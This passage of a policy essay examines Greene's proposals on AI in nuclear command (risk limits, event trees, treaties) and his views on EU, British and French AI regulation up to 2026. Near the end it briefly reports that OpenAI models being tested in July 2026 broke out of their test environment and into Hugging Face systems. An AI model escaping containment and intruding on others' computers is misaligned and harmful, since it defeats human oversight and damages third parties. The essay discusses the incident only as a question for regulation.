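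They want governments to estimate how likely accidents are and set limits on that likelihood, as regulators of civil nuclear power do. Early reactor regulators required particular safety features without estimating how likely any given accident was. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 began to estimate those likelihoods, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expanded its research into the method after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. By 1986 it had a benchmark that the average frequency of a large radioactive release should be below one in a million per reactor per year. Whether an operator meets such a target matters more than how. The commission illustrates this with a rule that a parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether the skydiver pulls a cord or a device opens it automatically.

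For nuclear command, Saltini and Pan suggest setting a goal that AI not raise the risk of nuclear use, and a measurable limit such as one accidental launch in ten million years. Engineers would test a system against the limit with an event tree, a diagram that starts with one fault and follows each way it could be caught or missed. In their example, the fault is a hallucinated threat, which backup systems may correct or operators may check against the original sensor data. If both safeguards fail, the false threat moves up the chain of command and leads to a recommendation to strike. The risk from that fault is its frequency multiplied by the chance that every safeguard fails, and the total risk is the sum across all possible starting faults.

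Some invented numbers show why this is useful. Suppose a false threat appears once a year, backup systems miss one in 1,000, operators miss one in 1,000 of those that remain, and leaders act on one in 100 of the rest. The risk is then 1 × 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.01, or one accidental launch in a hundred million years, well within the limit. If the same number of people are in the loop but the operators have come to trust the machine and miss one in ten, the risk rises a hundredfold to one in a million years, which is ten times the limit.

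The method has a weakness at the same point, because multiplying the chances together works only if each figure accounts for the failures before it. An operator who checks an alarm on a screen run by the same software will tend to miss the errors that the software misses. Saltini and Pan admit that their techniques handle human and organisational factors poorly, and that governments may find the risk impossible to quantify with confidence, or unacceptable even at its lowest. They think trying to quantify it would still be worthwhile, because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

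Their proposal would also be hard to verify. They say that broad safety goals are more practical than rigid rules for AI, which would be exceedingly difficult to verify. But a rival could check a claim of one in ten million only by studying the design of the whole command system, which is among a state's best-kept secrets. The limit therefore looks more useful as a standard for each country's own engineers than as a term in an agreement.

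Greene shares Saltini and Pan's premise, since his category of human-machine teaming covers failures that occur while a person is present. But he favors declarations and treaties, which are mostly the sort of prescriptions they distrust. The two approaches are compatible. A ban on autonomous launch removes one kind of accident completely, and a president can understand it without an event tree. Saltini and Pan themselves recommend that Washington and Beijing build on the Lima statement.

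Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, raises the same concern in the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, published in September 2025. He calls the US-China consensus encouraging but thinks it overshadows a harder problem. AI throughout the command system, and in intelligence systems beyond it, may give leaders false confidence in what they know, and they would have little control over that information even though the decision remained fully theirs.

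### Could AI make nuclear forces safer?

In January 2024, two of Greene's colleagues at CNAS argued that AI, properly used, could improve early warning and make it easier for a country's forces to survive a first strike (Depp and Scharre 2024). Both would strengthen deterrence, and a government that trusts its forces to survive has less reason to fire in haste. Depp and Scharre wanted to combine the speed and precision of machines with human flexibility, and saw automation bias as the main thing to avoid. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, likewise accepts that cautious use could help with intelligence and situational awareness. In the *PONI Live Debate*, held in early 2025 at CSIS, another Washington think tank, one side went further and argued that AI suits almost all of NC3, but not the authority to launch.

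Better warning would be a real gain, but attacks are so rare that most alarms could still be false. If the chance of a real attack on a given day is one in a million, and a warning system catches every attack but also gives a false alarm once in 10,000 days, an alarm has only about a 1 percent chance of being real. If AI cut false alarms tenfold, that chance would rise to about 9 percent. Operators who had heard far fewer false alarms might be readier to believe the next one, even though it would probably be false too. Fewer alarms also mean fewer chances for a disaster, so the improvement is worth having if training keeps operators sceptical. The Federation's workshop noted that the claimed benefits remain untested.

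Lin weighs the costs and benefits of each use separately. He rates an application as lower-risk if little is at stake, private companies are developing the same thing, people have time to review the output and there are clear ways to evaluate it. It should also be possible to isolate the system if it fails and to limit the damage. Software that predicts when a missile's cooling pump will need replacing does well on all these criteria, but software that decides whether a flash over the Pacific is a missile does badly on most of them, because the stakes are enormous, people have little time to review the output and there are no real attacks to test it on.

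He also argues that judging such a system requires considering the country's nuclear posture, meaning its forces, doctrine and command arrangements. The same warning software is more dangerous in a country that plans to launch on warning than in one that can wait because its submarines would survive an attack. This is a problem for any treaty that applies one rule to every nuclear-armed state. Lin thinks AI could strengthen human control in some settings, and a broad ban on AI in nuclear systems would prevent that. Greene's narrower treaty would still allow such uses if it covered only the launch of weapons.

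### Talks and studies since the paper

CNAS (2025) published *Averting AI Armageddon* three months after Greene's paper, in the same series as the 2023 report. Stokes wrote it with Colin Kahl, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Nicholas Lokker; Greene was not a co-author. *Averting AI Armageddon* starts from the way China's growing arsenal has turned a nuclear order once dominated by the United States and Russia into a more volatile, three-sided one. According to CNAS's summary, AI breakthroughs could add instability to that shift. Three rivals are harder to reassure than two, because a step that calms one may alarm another.

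By 2026 experts disagreed about how urgent the problem was. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September, warned that integration was under way without the necessary safety frameworks. It called on every nuclear-armed country to carry out a fail-safe review, an internal search for ways an error, accident or intrusion could lead to a launch. Peter W. Singer, who writes on technology and war, had argued in June that the fear was misdirected. His AI Frontiers article, *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, said that armed forces were adopting AI quickly but not for nuclear decisions. He noted that in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who is also the party leader, has the authority to launch.

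Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, partly support Singer. They reported that nuclear uses of AI were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although the Pentagon was still bringing AI into NC3 cybersecurity. It had used AI for intelligence and planning in operations in Iran. Singer is probably right that no government is about to let a model order a strike. But that does not answer Shanahan's concern about the intelligence and analysis that come before the order, because the Pentagon was adopting AI fastest for those tasks.

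Diplomatic progress has mostly been on communication. In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications and create their channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The pledge Trump and Xi made in Shenzhen that November is not limited to nuclear weapons, but it does not resolve the gap between using AI to inform a decision and using it to make one.

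Expert groups have increasingly looked for steps that do not need a treaty. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which reports on a roundtable held in February, found considerable room for policy on AI in NC3 and examined ways to use AI to reduce nuclear risks. The Rome Declaration, an appeal to halt an arms race in AI and nuclear weapons, calls for disarmament, longer decision times, crisis communications and fail-safe reviews. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* argues that governments can take practical measures such as updating hotlines and notifications while wider negotiations remain blocked. In November 2026, the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* called for agreements that turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards.

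Longer decision times may be the most valuable item on these lists, because they would help with nearly every failure that Greene's categories cover. With an hour, an officer can check a hallucinated missile against another radar, and a president can ask why the system reported such high confidence. Decision times depend less on software than on whether a country's forces could survive an attack, which a government can improve by itself. Greene's limited treaty has made less progress. Russia is the largest obstacle, since it had joined neither the Seoul text nor the Lima statement, and any agreement to keep machines from launching nuclear weapons would mean little without it.

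## How Europe should regulate and build AI

Between January and April 2024, before his paper on nuclear command, Greene published three short articles on AI policy in the EU, Britain and France. In all three, he worried more about rules holding back useful software than about harmful software.

The law behind all three is the EU AI Act, published in July 2024, which covers AI across the whole economy. It sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk, as the European Commission's *AI Act* explains. The Act bans practices in the highest level, such as social scoring and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. High-risk uses include software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or decides who gets a loan. Companies must have these systems assessed before selling them and keep checking them afterwards. For limited-risk systems, companies must be open about the use of AI,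 for example by telling people that a chatbot is a machine. All other uses count as minimal risk and carry no new duties.

General-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPTs do not fit this scheme, because one model has thousands of uses. The Commission's 2021 draft had no chapter on them. The Council and Parliament added one that regulates models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

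### Britain's plan against the EU's

In *UK Versus EU*, Greene (2024) sided with Britain. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had said he would not "rush to regulate". His government planned for regulators in each sector, such as healthcare or law enforcement, to apply existing laws, and it would add new rules where it saw a need.

Greene thought narrow rules could keep up with AI's rapid changes better, because a regulator can rewrite one sooner than the EU can update a law that covers everything. He also argued that most AI risks had not yet materialised in a form that required cross-sector law, and that nobody had clearly shown how AI would lead to many of the worst outcomes. In his view, the Act therefore sacrificed innovation for a hypothetical future, and he called it a "gut punch" to software that in some cases did not exist yet. He added that Britain's approach was closer to America's, which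 would make it easier for the two countries to work together.

*The EU AI Act*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests asking anyone who says the law is destroying European innovation to explain how. In his article, Greene gives only a general answer and names no product that the Act would stop.

He was more candid about Britain's weaknesses. He doubted that Sunak's government knew where existing law covered AI and where the gaps were. The government had created a central AI risk function to monitor dangers, but he was unsure it could give the regulators enough support. He also thought some officials might understand AI too superficially to regulate it well. These are large concessions because the British plan relies almost entirely on the regulators.

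Within months, an election weakened one of Greene's arguments. He had counted it as an advantage that the Conservatives could choose their own path for as long as they held power, while the EU needed agreement among its members. In July 2024 the Conservatives lost to Labour, which had promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. A policy that one government can change at will is flexible, but companies cannot plan around it. But Labour had still not published a bill by late 2025. It released a plan to promote AI in January 2025 and renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February. British policy stayed closer to the one Greene had praised than Labour's promise suggested.

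The comparison with Britain also leaves out the possibility that, without a broad AI law, the EU might have ended up with 27 national ones. Britain, as a single country, can use one set of sector rules instead. The legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024* gives the fear of diverging national rules as one of the two main motives for the Act. Greene quoted the Commission's point about the internal market but replied only to its point about risk. A small company in Lisbon that wants customers in Germany and Poland may well prefer one demanding law to three different ones.

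### The military exemption

A month earlier, Greene had argued in *The EU AI Act could hurt military innovation in Europe* (CNAS, 2024), written for Encompass Europe, that the Act would also affect European armed forces. The Act does not regulate the armed forces of EU members, but much of AI has both civilian and military uses, so rules for civilian products could discourage companies from developing systems that armies would later need. Greene noted that the law exempts exclusively military systems but said that this was "easier said than done". CEPA, his later employer, had published much the same argument while the EU was still negotiating the Act.

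Article 2(3) exempts AI systems to the extent that they are sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Recital 24, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, covers systems that also have other uses. Suppose a company makes facial recognition software. If it sells the software only to an army, the Act does not apply. If it sells the same software to a police force as well, it must comply with the Act, although the army's own use stays exempt. An army can also buy a product made for the police and use it, modified or not, without coming under the Act. If the police later borrow a system built for the army, they must make sure it complies.

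Greene was therefore right that the exemption does not protect a company with both kinds of customer, but the cost to the company depends on the civilian use. Software that predicts when lorries need repair carries almost no duties under the Act, even if the company also sells it to an army. The expensive rules apply to sensitive civilian uses, such as face recognition. Greene also made the bans sound wider than they are. He listed emotion recognition and biometric categorisation as prohibited, but the Act bans the first only in workplaces and education, and the second only when it deduces certain protected characteristics.

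His better point is that civil regulation indirectly affects which companies an army can buy from. The Atlantic Council's *Second order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* (2025) supports it, calling the boundaries of such exemptions porous at best and listing civil rules that shape the market among the dangers. If investors avoid a heavily regulated civilian field, an army will find fewer suppliers there a few years later. A company can escape the civil rules by selling only to armed forces. The German firm Helsing, which analyses satellite and radar data for troops, was already worth more than $1 billion in spring 2024, according to DW's *France is reaching for the stars in artificial intelligence* (2024).

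European defence technology has grown since he wrote. Oxford Analytica counts more than 230 new defence technology companies since 2022 and $1.5 billion of venture capital in 2025. GMF's *Guidelines for Advancing Transatlantic Defense Tech Collaboration* reports that American defence start-ups raised $14.2 billion in equity that year, which is more than nine times as much. Neither figure is a good test of Greene's forecast, because Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed European spending up, the Pentagon has far more to spend than any European ministry, and the Act's high-risk rules have not yet taken effect.

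Other critics think the exemption is too generous. Besliu (2026), in *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, worries about military systems moving into civilian use. Recital 24 covers that case, but applying it depends on someone noticing that a system has changed hands. The Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight spring 2026* (2026) objects that the exemption treats domestic surveillance and wartime targeting as one problem. It says that member states led by France pushed to keep the EU out of national security. An essay on Verfassungsblog, a site on constitutional law, adds that national security, which is exempt, is hard to separate from public security, which is not. A government that wants to monitor a protest with AI therefore has a reason to call it a national security matter. So the same exemption can leave a small dual-use company with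 the full cost of complying with the law while a security agency avoids it.

### France's chances

In *Will France Be the AI Hub of Continental Europe?* (April 2024), Greene judged France the country best placed to lead AI on the continent. President Emmanuel Macron had announced €500 million of new funding in 2023, and France had resisted stricter rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind most chatbots. Greene doubted that this would make France a global centre, and expected the United States, China and Britain to be the global centres instead. He thought France needed to work on its labour law, supply of engineers and investment.

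French labour law makes it hard to dismiss weak performers or cut jobs to save money. When Google wanted to lay people off in 2023, it had to negotiate voluntary departures with works councils. Greene wanted France to keep these protections but continue adjusting them with advice from industry, as Macron had already done for smaller firms. He repeated the point to DW in May, calling the labour code "very complex". In the same report, Véronique Ventos, co-founder of the Paris start-up NukkAI, said she had never considered it a hurdle, and credited French researchers and public support for start-ups. Both may be right, because dismissal rules matter much more to a company of Google's size that has hired too many people than to a young company trying to hire.

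On talent, Greene noted that the United States and China train more engineers, that foreign specialists still prefer America, and that French computer scientists earn less than those in competing countries. He thought France could attract workers with a better work-life balance, access to the EU's single market and a generous safety net. Local start-ups can also poach staff from American companies with offices in France. Greene did not mention that the protections employers dislike include some he thought would attract workers.

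Greene noted in the article that Mistral AI, the leading French developer, had raised more than €385 million, which he considered far too little if France wanted several such firms over a decade. He added that France drew only slightly more foreign venture capital for technology than Germany did. A government commission had recommended €5 billion a year for five years. Philippe Aghion, the economist who co-wrote its report, told DW that AI could add 0.8 percent a year to French GDP over ten years if the state invested at least that much.

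France attracted far more money than Greene had reason to expect. Microsoft promised €4 billion in May 2024. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Macron announced €109 billion of planned investment, more than four times the commission's total. These were mostly private pledges, and much of the money was for data centres. That September, Mistral raised €1.7 billion in a round led by ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines. Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern AI, left Meta in late 2025 and based his new company in Paris. France drew this investment and talent with its labour code largely intact, so Greene probably gave that obstacle too much weight. His doubt about France's global standing has held up better, because the leading AI companies are still American and Chinese, and a data centre in France may well run an American company's models.

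He also told DW that only the leaders in AI would "control the keys to the castle" and decide how autocracies use it. That is a reason to want democracies ahead if autocracies will be their customers, but China builds its own models and gives many of them away.

### Advice to the Paris summit

The November 2024 advice that Greene signed with Depp, Egan and Withers, for the organisers of the same Paris summit, asks for much more safety work than these articles do. His solo articles on Europe propose no tests for advanced models, while Depp and colleagues wanted governments to agree on when a model needs evaluation before its release. They admitted that the science of evaluation was immature, since small changes in method can alter a result and its practical meaning is often unclear. They also suggested that summits work on red lines and a public list of undesired uses of AI.

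They wrote that much of the argument over AI policy comes from uncertainty about what models will soon be able to do. A threshold based on training computation lets governments prepare before harm occurs without settling that argument, and it spares most developers because few train models that large. In February Greene had treated the same uncertainty as a reason to wait. The two positions can be consistent if he objected mainly to the number of companies the EU was regulating, but he has not said so, and the advice has four signatories, so it may not fully reflect his own view.

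The Act already contained a rule of the kind they wanted. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and it requires developers to evaluate such models. The summit ended with a broad joint declaration, which the four had advised against. Dozens of countries signed it, but the United States and Britain refused.

### Should law wait for harm?

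In *UK Versus EU*, Greene argues that governments should hold off on regulating until they understand both the problem and the side effects of their rules, but not wait so long that serious problems get out of hand. Almost anyone could accept that, but people disagree about who bears the consequences of a mistake and whether anyone would notice the harm.

The Commission's best argument for early rules is that harm from AI can be hard to detect. If software rejects a job applicant and nobody can find out why, the applicant cannot show that the decision was unfair. This could happen to ten thousand applicants without producing one proven case. A government that waits for proof of harm will therefore wait indefinitely, and will mistake the lack of proof for a lack of harm. Requiring companies to keep records and test for bias produces the missing evidence. This argument is strong for hiring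 and credit, but much weaker for faulty medical devices, where the injury is visible and a regulator already exists.

Early rules also make sense when the first accident would do too much damage for regulators to wait and learn from it. Greene accepts this elsewhere, since in 2023 he proposed a treaty to ban nuclear weapons that, as far as he knew, nobody had built.

But legislators who act early have to guess. An open letter to the EU's future AI officials, published by the Carnegie Endowment, observed that sorting AI into four risk levels assumes the risks are predictable and measurable, when nobody knows all the ways people will use it. The chapter on general-purpose models, which was added late, supports this point.

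AFP's *EU eyes tweaks to AI law to heed tech industry 'concerns'* (2025) reported that by November 2025 the Commission was considering changes to the Act after complaints from technology firms and several member states. A 2024 report on competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had warned that dense regulation could deter investment, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Paradoxes of the European Union’s AI Regulation*. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. It postponed them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It also reduced paperwork for smaller firms and narrowed the definition of a safety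 component, so that software that only assists users or improves performance is less likely to count as high-risk.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the Omnibus, acknowledges that compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. It attributes this to late preparations by national governments and to delays in the technical standards that tell companies how to meet the law's requirements. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard appeared only in October 2026. Greene had correctly warned of a drawn-out process that would need regular updates. His claim that the risks were too hypothetical to regulate has less support, because the EU postponed the high-risk rules but kept nearly all of them.

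Both camps dislike the result. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says the overregulation remains. White & Case likewise tells clients that they have more time but not much less work. On the other side, Tech Policy Press' *One Year On, EU AI Act Collides With New Political Reality* had warned in 2025 that the EU might dilute the Act's few crucial safeguards in the name of competitiveness. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) took a middle view, describing a partial rollback and accepting that fears of Europe falling behind were legitimate.

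The Omnibus also bans the sale and use in the EU, from December 2026, of AI systems meant to make sexual images of real people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. The Act's original list of bans did not include these systems, and the EU added them after "nudification" apps had spread. Greene recommends this order of events, but many people, mostly women, had become victims by then, which shows the harm in waiting. The ban also weakens his claim that broad laws adapt slowly. The EU went from proposal to amended law in about eight months, and it is not obvious that any single-sector regulator would have had the power to ban these apps everywhere.

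The AI safety incidents of 2026 are harder to fit into either plan. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes the most prominent one. In July, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on its own models when they broke out of the test environment and into some systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

In February 2024 Greene could reasonably say that nobody had shown how many of the feared outcomes would come about. After July 2026 that is much harder to say of AI systems that attack other people's computers. A British health or transport regulator would have had no reason to look at OpenAI's models before the incident. The EU's risk levels would not have helped much either, because they depend on what a product is for and OpenAI was still testing these models. The EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which are in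 a separate chapter and which Greene and his three colleagues recommended to the French, come closest to covering this case. Britain also deserves some credit because its AI Security Institute tests frontier models without an AI law that requires it, which is the kind of flexibility Greene admired.

OpenAI reported the escape to the EU's AI Office as well as to the public. The Institute for Law & AI doubts that the Act will reliably produce such reports. This is as much a problem for Greene's approach as for the EU's, because a government that plans to wait for evidence of harm needs companies to provide it, and some will do so only if a law already requires it.
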